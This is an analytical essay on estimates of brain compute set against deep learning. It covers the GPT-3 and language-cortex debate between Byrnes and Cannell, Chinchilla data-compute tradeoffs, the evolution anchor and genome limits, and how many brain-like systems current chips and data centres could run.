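### GPT-3 and the brain's language areas

Comparing a language model with only the parts of the brain that handle language removes some of the mismatch. In a debate with Byrnes in the comments on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Jacob Cannell compared GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with the language areas of the cortex. He assumed that these areas perform 10^13 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds, which gives 10^22 FLOP. GPT-3's training took 3×10^23 FLOP, or 30 times as much. Cannell called the two "fairly close", and suspected that the brain gives up some compute efficiency to learn from less data.

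Byrnes treated the language areas as about a tenth of the cortex. If they also do a tenth of the whole brain's computation, Cannell's figure implies 10^14 FLOP/s for the brain. Higher estimates change the result:

| Whole brain (FLOP/s) | Language areas (FLOP/s) | Over 10^9 seconds (FLOP) | GPT-3's training compared with the language areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 10^13 | 10^22 | 30 times as much |
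| 10^15 | 10^14 | 10^23 | 3 times as much |
| 10^17 | 10^16 | 10^25 | About a thirtieth as much |

The ratio falls to 3 at Carlsmith's best guess and below 1 at the top of his main range. It equals 1 at a whole-brain rate of 3×10^15 FLOP/s, well within that range. Cannell's own estimates fall on both sides of 1. In an earlier forecast of AI progress, he put the language areas at 10^24 FLOP, about three times GPT-3's total.

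The obvious objection is that GPT-3 never used language as well as people do. Cannell acknowledged that LLMs of its generation lacked long-term memory, coherence and general reasoning, but argued that people rely on other parts of the brain for these, such as the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex. He thought GPT-3 had learned roughly what the language areas learn. Another commenter replied that the hardest part of the question was how much capacity human-level language requires, and that assuming a 2022 model already had enough came close to assuming the answer.

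If the objection is right, its effect depends on the brain estimate. At 10^14 or 10^15 FLOP/s, GPT-3 used more compute than the language areas and learned less, so the efficiency gap is larger than a factor of 30 or 3, respectively. At 10^17, GPT-3 learned less but also used less compute, so the comparison doesn't show which is more efficient. GPT-3 was also better than people at some things, such as memorising whole pages after training on them once. Gwern notes that even its smaller predecessor, GPT-2, seems to predict the next word better than people can.

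Cannell supported his comparison with brain-imaging studies in which the internal activity of language models predicted activity in people's language areas. He took this as evidence that the models and these brain areas compute mostly the same thing. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which the visual cortex really is a convolutional network, but scientists have invented only a cruder kind, which connects every unit in one layer to every unit in the next. They would find similar features at similar depths in their network and the cortex, and might conclude that the cortex was the cruder kind too. They could easily miss that the cortex learned from far fewer examples. Similar activity is therefore poor evidence that two systems learn equally efficiently.

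Byrnes didn't think the brain accomplishes more per operation than GPT-3. He guessed that two passes through GPT-3 do about as much as 0.3 seconds of activity in the brain's language areas and use a tenth of the FLOP. If so, any advantage the brain has over deep learning would have to come from how it learns or from abilities GPT-3 lacked.

### What GPT-3's abilities cost now

GPT-3 reflects the deep learning methods of 2020, and developers can now train a model of the same quality with much less compute. Cannell's ratio of 30 would disappear if algorithms had become 1.8 times more efficient each year for six years. Epoch AI's past estimates for language models are in line with a threefold improvement a year. At that rate, the improvement over six years is about 700-fold, and training a model with GPT-3's abilities would now take about 4×10^20 FLOP.

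A single H100 chip running at 40% of its top 8-bit speed could do that in about six days. At $2 an hour, renting the chip would cost about $300. GPT-3's original 3×10^23 FLOP would take the same chip 12 years and cost about $210,000.

On these assumptions, deep learning now needs one twenty-fifth of the compute that Cannell assigned to the language areas. Some of the improvement may come from better training text, including text that larger models generated or selected, and the figure excludes the compute those models used. Even so, a large part of the efficiency gap in the 2020 comparison may have closed. The remaining argument for a gap in language is mostly that people can do things GPT-3 could not.

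### Spending compute to save data

Language models train on far more words than people hear or read. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, 1,500 times as many as the 200 million that Patel estimates for a person by adulthood. Its training used about 10^12 FLOP per token, while the brain's language areas use between 5×10^13 and 5×10^16, on the estimates in the table above. The brain may therefore do 50 to 50,000 times as much computation for each word, which could partly explain why it learns more from each one.

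Deep learning allows the same trade. In 2022, DeepMind researchers fitted a formula, usually called Chinchilla after one of their models, to the results of many training runs. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, write it as:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the error that no model could remove, and the other letters are constants. A larger model shrinks the second term and more data shrinks the third. Training compute is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade model size against data. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) compares this tradeoff to taking a photograph, where a wide aperture with a short exposure can gather as much light as a narrow aperture with a long one.

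DeepMind's published exponents were 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β. Starting from the combination that reaches a given loss with the least compute, the formula gives these costs for using less data:

| Training data | Model size | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 2.4 times | 1.2 times |
| A fifth | 32 times | 6 times |
| An eighth | 12,000 times | 1,500 times |

Using a larger model can save a little data for little extra compute, but larger savings soon require enormous amounts of compute. Even an infinitely large model would reduce the data needed by a factor of only (1 + β/α)^(1/β), or about 8.5.

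Patel used this limit, which he rounded to 10, in June 2026. He estimated that people learn from thousands to millions of times less data than models, and concluded that they must be on "a different scaling curve altogether". *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that the brain's size helps it learn from little data but requires more computation. The brain has about 150 trillion synapses, 15 times the rumoured 10 trillion parameters of Anthropic's Mythos. By the Chinchilla formula, however, a model 15 times larger would still need about a quarter as much data as the smaller one. A reader brought up Patel's limit in the comments on the post for this reason.

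The limit is less firm than Patel made it sound. Bryant and Liu point out that researchers calibrated the formula on models that had plenty of data and read it only once. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes models limited to 200 million tokens of data, the number Patel gives for a person. With standard methods, making a model larger or repeating the data more eventually made it worse, because it memorised the text instead of learning general patterns. Stronger penalties against memorising fixed this, and combining the predictions of many separately trained models helped further. The researchers estimated that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to do as well, even with unlimited compute.

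Deep learning can therefore reduce the data needed by more than the older methods allowed, although a factor of five is tiny compared with a factor of thousands. The comparison also uses loss, and people are poor at guessing the next token. A person and a model with the same loss would not have the same abilities, so Patel's limit isn't a direct estimate of how much data a model needs to match a person's abilities.

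One of the post's other explanations for the data gap is that children learn from more than words. By age 12, the signals from a child's eyes have carried about 15 times as much information as the text used to train a frontier model, according to the post. Patel and Byrnes both reply that blind and deafblind people are just as intelligent as everyone else, which makes it hard to believe that the quantity of sensory data matters so much.

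Another explanation is that brains practise in imagination. EfficientZero V2, a game-playing program, learns a model of how a game works and plans its moves inside that model. After the equivalent of two hours of real play on each of 26 Atari games, its average score was above the human benchmark, though people beat it on 11 of them. Byrnes objects to calling such programs efficient learners, because games played in the imagination are still practice. A comparison of total compute already accounts for his objection, because it includes the compute used for imagined moves.

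Trained models can also pick up new tasks quickly. The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 test puts players in unfamiliar environments. OpenAI quotes the foundation's Greg Kamradt as saying that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human benchmark on 96% of the levels. This is evidence against Patel's claim that models remain slow learners after their general training, but the test doesn't measure how much computation the model does before each action. The test also involves learning games, which takes much less time than learning a profession.

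The main disagreement relevant to the overhang argument is whether one algorithm can reduce the need for both data and compute. The post's author thinks that most methods that would close the data gap require more compute, and that training an AGI would take at least a thousand times what the best consumer graphics chip could provide. Byrnes thinks one such chip might be enough. People's ability to learn from few words doesn't show which of them is right, because it is consistent with the brain doing either little computation or an enormous amount.

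### Are human brains undertrained?

If the brain uses extra compute to make up for limited data, it may use more than its learning algorithm requires. The researcher Carl Shulman made an argument of this kind on the Dwarkesh Podcast. An animal with a long childhood may die before it can use what it learned. If a mouse-sized creature has a 50% chance of dying every three months, fewer than one in a thousand survives a 30-month childhood. By contrast, training a model for ten times as long costs only about ten times as much. Shulman concluded that animals, including people, get far too little training for the size of their brains, and that under Chinchilla scaling, a brain as large as ours should get "many millions of years of education".

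The arithmetic roughly supports him. A common rule drawn from the Chinchilla results is to train on 20 tokens per parameter. If each of the brain's 10^14 synapses counts as a parameter, the optimal amount of training data is 2×10^15 tokens. At 200 million words every 18 years, a person would need 180 million years to take in that much. Patel estimates that counting all the senses would raise the total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. At 100 billion, the time falls to 360,000 years.

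A machine with the brain's learning algorithm could reach the same ability with less compute by training a smaller network for longer. The efficiency gap would then be larger than the compute ratio. This would strengthen the case for an overhang most at the higher estimates of brain compute. At 10^17 FLOP/s, for example, the language areas used about 30 times as much compute as GPT-3, but a 30-fold reduction from training a smaller network for longer would make them equal.

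Some biological evidence suggests that brains are larger than their abilities require. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* cites cases of children who lose a large part of the brain early in life, sometimes an entire hemisphere, and still develop surprisingly well.

But Shulman applies a rule for language models to the brain, which may not follow it. A synapse may not be equivalent to one parameter, and Byrnes suspects that counting synapses overstates the brain's capacity by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Even if the factor is 1,000, the ideal education would still take 360 to 180,000 years, but the mismatch and the likely saving would be much smaller. Nobody knows how to convert a year of human experience into tokens either, and the count differs hugely depending on whether it includes only words or all the senses.

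Gwern's essay offers a reason why the saving might not exist. It proposes that a very large network, trained briefly and aggressively on a small and varied set of examples, learns general rules because the training is too brief for it to memorise much. This would explain why people forget most of what they read but make few of the baffling mistakes that LLMs make. Gwern considers the idea unlikely and suggests testing it by training models with trillions of parameters for relatively few steps. If it is correct, a smaller brain with a longer education would know more facts but understand less, and much of the compute that looks wasted would be necessary.

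## Should evolution count as part of the brain's training?

Hundreds of millions of years of natural selection have shaped a newborn's brain, so a compute estimate that counts only learning after birth may leave out most of the brain's training. A language model, by contrast, starts from random numbers. In *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, Hannun (2021) distinguishes what an individual learns in a lifetime from the knowledge a species accumulates through evolution and passes on in its genome. If the estimate for the brain should include both, deep learning may take less compute to produce intelligence than biology did.

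### The evolution anchor

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report included an *evolution anchor*, which is the total computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons appeared. She gave it a weight of 10% in her forecast, twice the weight of the lifetime anchor. It multiplies three rough figures:

- **Time:** the first neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, which she rounded to 10^16 seconds.
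- **Animals:** about 10^21 were alive at any moment.
- **Computation per animal:** each nervous system performed about 10^4 FLOP/s.

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

The typical animal in this calculation is a nematode, a tiny worm. Nematodes are so numerous that together they perform about 10^25 FLOP/s, slightly more than seven billion people do at 10^15 FLOP/s each. For most of history there were far fewer people, or none.

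Training Grok 4 took 5×10^26 FLOP, as much as evolution used in 50 seconds. If evolution counts as part of the brain's training, the brain took 200 trillion times as much compute to train as Grok 4.

A different brain compute estimate would change that factor, because the anchor relies on the same assumptions about neurons. A nematode has about 7,500 synapses, so 10^4 FLOP/s allows slightly more than 1 FLOP/s per synapse. Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s for the human brain allows 1 to 10 FLOP/s per synapse. Anyone who thinks a human synapse needs a hundredth as much compute should lower the nematode's figure too, so the table scales both together.

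| Brain compute estimate (FLOP/s) | Lifetime-learning budget (FLOP) | Evolution (FLOP) | Evolution compared with Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 10^39 | 2×10^12 times as much |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 10^41 | 2×10^14 times as much |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 10^43 | 2×10^16 times as much |
| 10^25 | 10^34 | 10^51 | 2×10^24 times as much |

In every row, evolution took more compute than Grok 4's training, and 10^17 times as much as a human lifetime. If both anchors favored the same brain estimate, that would not be evidence for the estimate, because an error in the computation per synapse would affect both equally.

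Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, had made a similar calculation. They assumed 10^25 neurons over a billion years and found that a computer would need 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s to simulate the whole period in one year. The range comes from how much detail the model of each neuron includes, since the number of neurons and the length of time are fixed. The low end looks like a mistake, because their simplest models take at least 1 FLOP/s per neuron, which gives a minimum of 10^34 FLOP/s.

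### How firm is 10^41?

One objection is that the evolution anchor counts neurons but omits the environment they responded to. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, points out that a program learning Go has to keep track of the board as well as run its network. Rerunning evolution would also require simulating an environment, and the compute needed depends on how realistic that environment has to be. Sempere estimates that Minecraft needs about 5×10^11 FLOP/s. Running it for 10^16 seconds would take 5×10^27 FLOP, which is negligible next to the anchor's 10^41 FLOP. But Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, list a proposal to simulate the whole Earth at the level of molecules, which would take 10^60 FLOP.

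Ahuja and Schmidt instead started from the energy the Earth has received from the Sun. If living things turned all of it into computation as efficiently as a human body does, the total would be about 2×10^40 FLOP, or 6×10^40 at the brain's efficiency. These results are close to Cotra's, but they aren't an independent check either, because calculating how many FLOP a brain gets from a joule requires an estimate of its FLOP/s.

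There are stronger reasons to think that 10^41 FLOP overestimates what a search for intelligence requires. Shulman and Bostrom note that natural selection wasn't directed at intelligence. Much of it went into things like the contest between immune systems and parasites, and evolution kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. An engineer running an evolutionary search could avoid much of this waste. They thought this might reduce the compute needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude and found no good way to choose between these. A reduction of 5 orders of magnitude would leave 10^36 FLOP, far more than any training run has used, while a reduction of 15 would leave 10^26, less than Grok 4 used.

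### What fits in a genome

The main reply to the objection is that evolution produced the brain's learning algorithm, but individuals do most of the learning during their lifetimes. Byrnes makes this case in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. He compares the genome to the source code for training a model, a person's lifetime of learning to the training run, and an adult's way of thinking to the trained model. In this analogy, evolution corresponds to the engineers who wrote the code, so its computation counts as research rather than training.

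The human genome is too small to list the strength of every synapse in the brain. It has about 3 billion base pairs, each of which can take four values and so holds 2 bits. That makes 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, and only some of it concerns the brain. The brain has at least 10^14 synapses, so the genome has at most one bit for every 17,000 of them. Most of what distinguishes an adult's synapses from random ones therefore has to come from experience, or from general rules that apply to huge numbers of synapses at once.

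Still, 750 megabytes is about the size of all the text that Patel thinks a person takes in by adulthood, assuming four characters per token. A small amount of built-in knowledge can also save a lot of learning. For example, a convolutional network doesn't have to learn that an object looks the same wherever it appears in a picture, because a few lines of code build in that rule. Cotra suggested that babies might be born with some grasp of faces, the edges of objects and the structure of languages. The genome has room for all of these, but not for a large store of facts.

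*The Genomic Code* (Mitchell and Cheney, 2024) proposes a rival analogy, in which the genome is like the compressed core of a generative model, a neural network that produces new examples of what it has learned. Evolution trains the weights, and the growing organism unpacks them. On this view, evolution did do something like training. But the proposal is about how the genome encodes the form of the whole organism, and compressed weights are subject to the same limit. Unpacking 750 megabytes can produce a very elaborate brain without adding any knowledge that wasn't in the genome or the surroundings.

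Built-in knowledge is a problem for Byrnes's scenario. He expects programmers to work out the cortex's learning algorithm, ignore most of the rest of the brain and write their own reward signals by trial and error. If the parts they ignore direct a baby's attention to faces and voices, the programmers' system would start with less built-in knowledge than a baby and might need more than a lifetime's compute to catch up.

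### Is a short program easy to find?

A small genome limits how much evolution could have stored in it, but it is poor evidence that the brain's algorithm is easy to discover. Finding even a 32-byte encryption key by trial and error could take 10^77 guesses.

Cotra used mice to test whether genome size determines how much compute the search needs. Mice and humans have genomes of essentially the same length. She calculated that if compute depended mainly on that length, developers in 2020 could have spent about $2 million to train a system that learned new games the way a mouse-sized brain might. Various attempts had failed, which she took as substantial evidence that a short genome doesn't mean the search needs little compute.

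Byrnes argues separately that people can find the algorithm. He says automated search suits programs that take little compute to run but are very complicated, such as image classifiers, which have to capture what trucks and trees look like. It suits learning algorithms less well because they take too much compute to test by the million, and they rest on simple principles, such as the idea that things are often made of other things. People designed every well-known learning algorithm by hand, just as the Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds without having to repeat the evolution of flight.

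This record is encouraging, but it includes only algorithms that people have designed. Some learning algorithms, possibly including the brain's, may be too intricate for people to design, and the record would look much the same whether or not such algorithms exist.

Evolution's success doesn't show how much search it usually takes to produce intelligence, either. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that intelligence is so hard to evolve that it appears on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. Anyone asking the question would still live on one of those planets, so Earth's 10^41 FLOP could be the compute used by an extraordinarily lucky search. How seriously to take this possibility depends on unsettled questions about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the evolutionary record rules out many, but not all, of the ways intelligence could be that hard to evolve.

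If evolution needed luck to produce the human brain, that luck matters less to neuroscientists, who can study a working brain without repeating the search that produced it.

### Counting the same costs for AI

If the brain's training compute includes evolution's search for its design, AI's training compute should include the search for AI designs too. AI labs run many experiments before the final training run, generate synthetic data, and train models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share of three companies' R&D compute spending that went to the final training runs of released models.

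| Company | R&D compute spending over about a year | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

These companies therefore spent between four and ten times as much on R&D compute as on the final runs. The ratio in FLOP is probably lower, because chips sit idle more often during experiments. The OpenAI figure is also rough, because Epoch AI based it on reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors before the year ended, and had to guess how many years the company was spreading its research costs across. If xAI's experiments added as much as OpenAI's seem to have, Grok 4's total would rise to about 5×10^27 FLOP.

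OpenAI's research compute is tiny next to evolution's. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025 and split its compute that year about evenly between R&D and serving customers. If all those chips had worked on research at their top 16-bit speed for a whole year, they would have performed about 5×10^28 FLOP. Evolution's 10^41 FLOP is two trillion times as much.

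AI also depends on work that people did before training began. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) estimates the cost of paying people to write the training text of 64 language models. At 30 words a minute and $3.85 an hour, the writing would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model, and several datasets would cost more than $10 billion. At that wage, $10 billion pays for 2.6 billion hours of work. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would perform about 9×10^27 FLOP in that time, nearly 20 times the compute used to train Grok 4. Writing 30 words a minute also leaves little time to think and none to learn the subject.

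But people learn from other people's work too. A student who masters calculus in a year relies on centuries of mathematics. The people who wrote the training text and designed the models also have brains that evolved. Counting evolution's 10^41 FLOP only for the brain makes it look as if the brain needed more training compute than AI. A complete account would add that figure to both sides, and it would cancel out.

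### Finding the algorithm and using it

The size of an algorithmic overhang depends on how much compute it would take to use a better algorithm once someone had it. Evolution's computation is therefore irrelevant, just as someone who downloads a program doesn't have to repeat the years of work that went into writing it. The new system could also learn from existing text.

Researchers would still need compute for experiments. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes guesses that one or two full-length training runs might be enough, along with many smaller studies. Suppose the whole effort took ten times the compute of one human lifetime. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, that would be 10^25 FLOP, a fiftieth of Grok 4's final training run. At 10^17 FLOP/s, it would be 10^27 FLOP, twice that run, leaving little or no saving in compute.

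AI companies may already benefit from the difference between finding a method and using it. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders what works. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits this expectation, but Z.ai's share doesn't, and three companies are too few to show whether the expectation is right.

The timing of a jump depends on how much compute it takes to find the algorithm, and evolution gives a rough upper limit. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a look back at Cotra's forecast, reports that effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year, with actual compute growing 3.6-fold and algorithms becoming 3 times as efficient. At that pace, it would take about 14 years to get from Grok 4 to 10^41 FLOP. Actual compute would have to grow about 50-million-fold in that time, so brute force is unlikely to find the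 algorithm soon.

Researchers who understood how the cortex learns could skip nearly all of evolution's search. The search's FLOP count can't be used to predict when such an insight might come, and the record since 2020 is of little help. Algorithmic efficiency improved far faster than the 30% or so a year that Cotra had assumed, but the gains came from refining deep learning. The same retrospective found that no new paradigm had replaced deep learning as of 2026.

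## Could today's chips run a system as capable as a brain under each estimate?

One gaming card could run a system as capable as a brain if 10^13 FLOP/s is enough, and one data-centre chip could if 10^15 FLOP/s is enough. If 10^22 FLOP/s is needed, even the largest data centre in the world could not run one such system at the speed of a brain. These estimates use the chips' peak speeds, and a brain-like algorithm might run far more slowly on chips designed for other work.

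Speed matters more for running a system than for training it, because one that operates at a thousandth of human speed is not much use for working with people.

### How many brains could each machine run?

The smallest machine in the comparison is Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card that performs about 8×10^13 FLOP/s. The data-centre chip is Nvidia's GB200. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) lists a rack of 72 GB200s at 7.2×10^17 operations per second on 4-bit numbers, or 10^16 per chip. On 16-bit numbers, each chip performs about 2.5×10^15 operations per second. Colossus 2, the largest data centre, has the equivalent of about 1.5 million H100s, each performing about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits.

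The world's stock of AI chips is harder to estimate. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, of which about 16 million were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth continued through 2026, the equivalent of roughly 40 million H100s would be running by December. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) gives figures for July that imply 44 million, but they seem to include sites still under construction.

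| Hardware | Peak FLOP/s | Brains at 10^13 | At 10^15 | At 10^18 | At 10^22 | At 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 8×10^13 | 8 | 0.08 | 0.00008 | 8×10^-9 | 8×10^-12 |
| GB200 | 2.5×10^15 | 250 | 2.5 | 0.0025 | 2.5×10^-7 | 2.5×10^-10 |
| Colossus 2 | 1.5×10^21 | 150 million | 1.5 million | 1,500 | 0.15 | 0.00015 |
| World's AI chips | 4×10^22 | 4 billion | 40 million | 40,000 | 4 | 0.004 |

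Colossus 2 has enough compute for 1.5 million brains if a brain requires 10^15 FLOP/s, but for about a seventh of one if it requires 10^22 FLOP/s. It has enough for at least one brain under any estimate up to 1.5×10^21 FLOP/s. For all the world's AI chips together, that limit is 4×10^22 FLOP/s.

The last two columns estimate the compute needed to emulate a brain, so a fraction there means only that the hardware would simulate a brain's biology more slowly than real time. Some abilities need a much smaller system than a brain. Byrnes thinks a network with fewer than 50 million parameters can play superhuman chess, while a honeybee has about a billion synapses.

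No single developer could use all the compute in the bottom row. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute together used about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, less than half of what was running. The record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, a data centre could emulate one brain in real time by mid-2028 if doing so takes 10^22 FLOP/s, but the largest site Epoch lists for the start of that year would reach only about 4×10^21.

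Opinions differ widely on where AGI would fall in the table. In early 2023, 108 people on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a median of 3×10^17 FLOP/s for running a human-level AI five years after its first demonstration. At that figure, Colossus 2 could run 5,000 such AIs. Byrnes thought the median was more than a thousand times too high. He gave a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an RTX 4090 could run an AGI that does science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, once people had spent a few years refining the algorithm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has said he wouldn't be surprised if people eventually got AGI to run on a home computer from 1995.

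### Why peak speed can mislead

Peak FLOP/s measures how fast a chip does arithmetic on numbers it has already loaded. A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them, and fetching is much slower than multiplying. A GB200 can read about 8×10^12 bytes per second from its main memory, so in the time it takes to read one byte, it could do about 300 operations on 16-bit numbers. Unless the chip uses each number it fetches many times, most of its arithmetic units are idle.

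Epoch AI modeled a GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6, a language model with a trillion parameters. At half a byte each, the parameters take up 500 gigabytes. On Epoch's assumptions, the rack reads all of them each time it produces a new token, and each reading takes nearly a millisecond. One reading can serve many users, because the rack applies each parameter to everybody's text before moving on. With requests of moderate length, total output keeps rising until about 870 people share the rack, at which point arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Epoch also fitted its calculations to 111 test runs of a closely related model and found that the chips reached only about 65% of their specified peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their specified peak memory speed.

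A thousand identical copies of a system could share one reading of their parameters. This would be harder for brain-like systems that keep learning while they work, an ability Byrnes considers essential to AGI. Copies that had learned different things would have different parameters, so the chips would have to read a thousand sets.

Peak speed is also a poor guide to progress. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Nobody has a brain-like algorithm to test in this way.

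### Cannell's objection

In the comments on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Cannell agreed with Byrnes that about 10^14 signals cross the brain's synapses each second. But he argued that reproducing them on a graphics chip would take about 10^17 FLOP/s, or a thousand operations per signal instead of Byrnes's one.

His reason is that the brain's connections are sparse. Each neuron connects to only a small share of the neurons around it. Graphics chips reach their top speed on dense matrices, which are full grids of numbers. To put a patch of cortex into such a grid, a programmer gives every possible connection an entry and writes zero where no connection exists, and the chip then multiplies by the zeros along with everything else. Cannell estimated that at least nine entries in ten would be zero, so 10^14 synapses would need a grid of 10^15 entries. Updating all of them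 100 times a second takes:

10^15 entries × 100 updates per second = 10^17 FLOP/s

The zeros account for a factor of 10. The remaining factor of 100 comes from updating synapses that have received no spike. Cannell thought the cerebellum would take even more compute, because its connections are sparser.

A program could skip the zeros and the idle synapses, but memory bandwidth would then limit its speed. Running one brain is like serving one user, since the chip uses a synapse's strength only once each time it fetches it from memory. Cannell allowed about one byte of reading per operation, so 10^14 signals per second would require reading 10^14 bytes per second. An RTX 4090 reads 10^12 bytes per second, so the program would need 100 cards, however fast each card could multiply.

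Even 100 cards would be too few if every synapse also needed a byte of storage. Storing 100 terabytes would take about 4,200 RTX 4090s, which have 24 gigabytes each. Another commenter made a similar calculation for 68 trillion connections updated a thousand times a second. He found that 17 H100s could do the arithmetic, but storing the connections would take 68 terabytes. At 80 gigabytes per chip, that is 850 H100s.

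The memory limit also lowers the number of brains the world's AI chips could run. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), all the AI chips shipped from 2022 to the end of 2025 could together read about 7×10^19 bytes per second. That is enough to run about 700,000 brains if each needs Cannell's 10^14 bytes per second. Judged by peak arithmetic, the chips sold by then could run about 200 million brains at 10^14 FLOP/s each.

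### How much does a brain store?

Byrnes replied that an algorithm doesn't have to copy the brain's wiring. If the brain represents an idea by a random set of active neurons, a program could use a serial number instead. Neurons in the cortex form tightly connected groups of about 100, called minicolumns, and a programmer who knew what a minicolumn does might write it as a single unit. Cannell's thousandfold penalty applies to a program that imitates the network synapse by synapse, and Byrnes expects nobody to need such a program.

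He also argued that an adult brain stores only about 10 gigabytes of information, little enough to fit on one gaming card. He started from GPT-3, whose 175 billion parameters take up 700 gigabytes in a common format, and guessed that they would compress to 100 gigabytes. He also guessed that GPT-3 holds about 100 times as much knowledge as any one person about subjects such as vocabulary, celebrity gossip and insects, so a person's knowledge of this kind would take up about 1 gigabyte. At least a tenth of the cortex seems to store such knowledge, so the whole cortex would hold about 10 gigabytes. As a check, he noted that storing 100 bits every second for 25 years gives the same total, and he thought even that rate rather high.

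Ten gigabytes is about 10^11 bits, or a thousandth of a bit for each of the brain's 10^14 synapses. Byrnes found this inefficiency easiest to explain in the primary visual cortex, where, unlike in a convolutional network, hundreds of thousands of small patches each have to learn separately to detect edges. But the visual cortex is only 18% of the neocortex. For the rest, he suggested that synapses perform calculations as well as store information, so a fact used in 1,000 different calculations might need 1,000 synapses.

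An RTX 4090 could read 10 gigabytes 100 times a second, which Byrnes thought was probably enough for human-speed thinking. People also don't seem to search their whole memory with every thought. Someone looking at a painting may not notice that it resembles a drawing a friend made at school until the friend mentions the drawing. Byrnes inferred that most memories stay inactive until another thought prompts them, so a chip might need to read only a small part of the stored data at any moment.

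Cannell accepted that the brain's information might compress to much less than 100 terabytes, but denied that the compressed version would take little compute to run. Compact storage usually requires extra computation. He gave the example of neural networks that store a three-dimensional scene in very little space, where the program has to use every parameter to find the colour of a single point. With a larger file organised as a tree or a lookup table, the program can go almost straight to the entry it needs. If the brain's synapses work like the larger file, compressing them to 10 gigabytes could save memory but use far more FLOP. Byrnes doubted this because, by his rough comparison with GPT-3, the brain didn't seem to do more thinking per operation.

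### The 2024 corrections

Byrnes added two corrections in June 2024. The first was to the figure of 10 gigabytes. A reader had reminded him of people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. As compressed text, those would take about 3 gigabytes. But Peek also memorised phone books, which compress less well, and Byrnes couldn't tell how much visual detail Peek had stored with the words, so he raised his upper limit to 100 gigabytes.

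Byrnes wrote that this made little difference to his conclusions, and he kept the 75% figure. But the 100-gigabyte figure weakens the argument that one gaming card has enough memory, because an RTX 4090 holds only a quarter of that. The argument still works for a single data-centre chip, since a GB200 has about 186 gigabytes and could read 100 of them 80 times a second.

The second correction was that a system can store much less information than it has the capacity to store. Byrnes gave the example of a language model with 100 billion randomly set parameters that is then trained on a single token, which has an enormous capacity but has learned almost nothing. He had estimated how much an adult knows, and the brain may need much more capacity than that to learn it.

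He came to think that spare capacity helps a learner keep track of a vast number of possible ideas about the world, nearly all of them false, while evidence gradually builds up for the few worth taking seriously. This would explain why developers often get better results by training a large model and then compressing it than by training a small one from the start. After training, they can discard the ideas that the evidence didn't support.

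A system that had stopped learning could therefore run from the compressed version, while one that kept learning might need the full capacity. Byrnes guessed that fewer than 1% of the brain's signals involve updating the unlikely ideas, so a program could do nearly all its work from a small store and use the large one occasionally. He said this distinction gave him a specific reason to worry that memory bandwidth might be a serious constraint after all.

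The table shows how many chips one brain-like system would need under each assumption. Each row covers only one requirement, but the hardware has to meet every requirement that applies.

| Requirement | RTX 4090s | GB200s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 FLOP/s at peak speed | 1.2 | 0.04 |
| 10^17 FLOP/s, for dense matrices | 1,200 | 40 |
| Reading 10^14 bytes per second | 100 | 13 |
| Storing 10 gigabytes | 0.4 | 0.05 |
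| Storing 100 gigabytes | 4 | 0.5 |
| Storing 100 terabytes, a byte per synapse | 4,200 | 540 |

### What a poor fit would do to the overhang

If 10^14 FLOP/s is enough to match a brain and Colossus 2 consisted entirely of about 600,000 GB200s, its peak arithmetic speed would be enough to run 15 million brain-like systems. If each system had to read 10^14 bytes per second, memory bandwidth would limit the number to 48,000. If each also needed its own 100 terabytes of memory, the number would fall to about 1,100.

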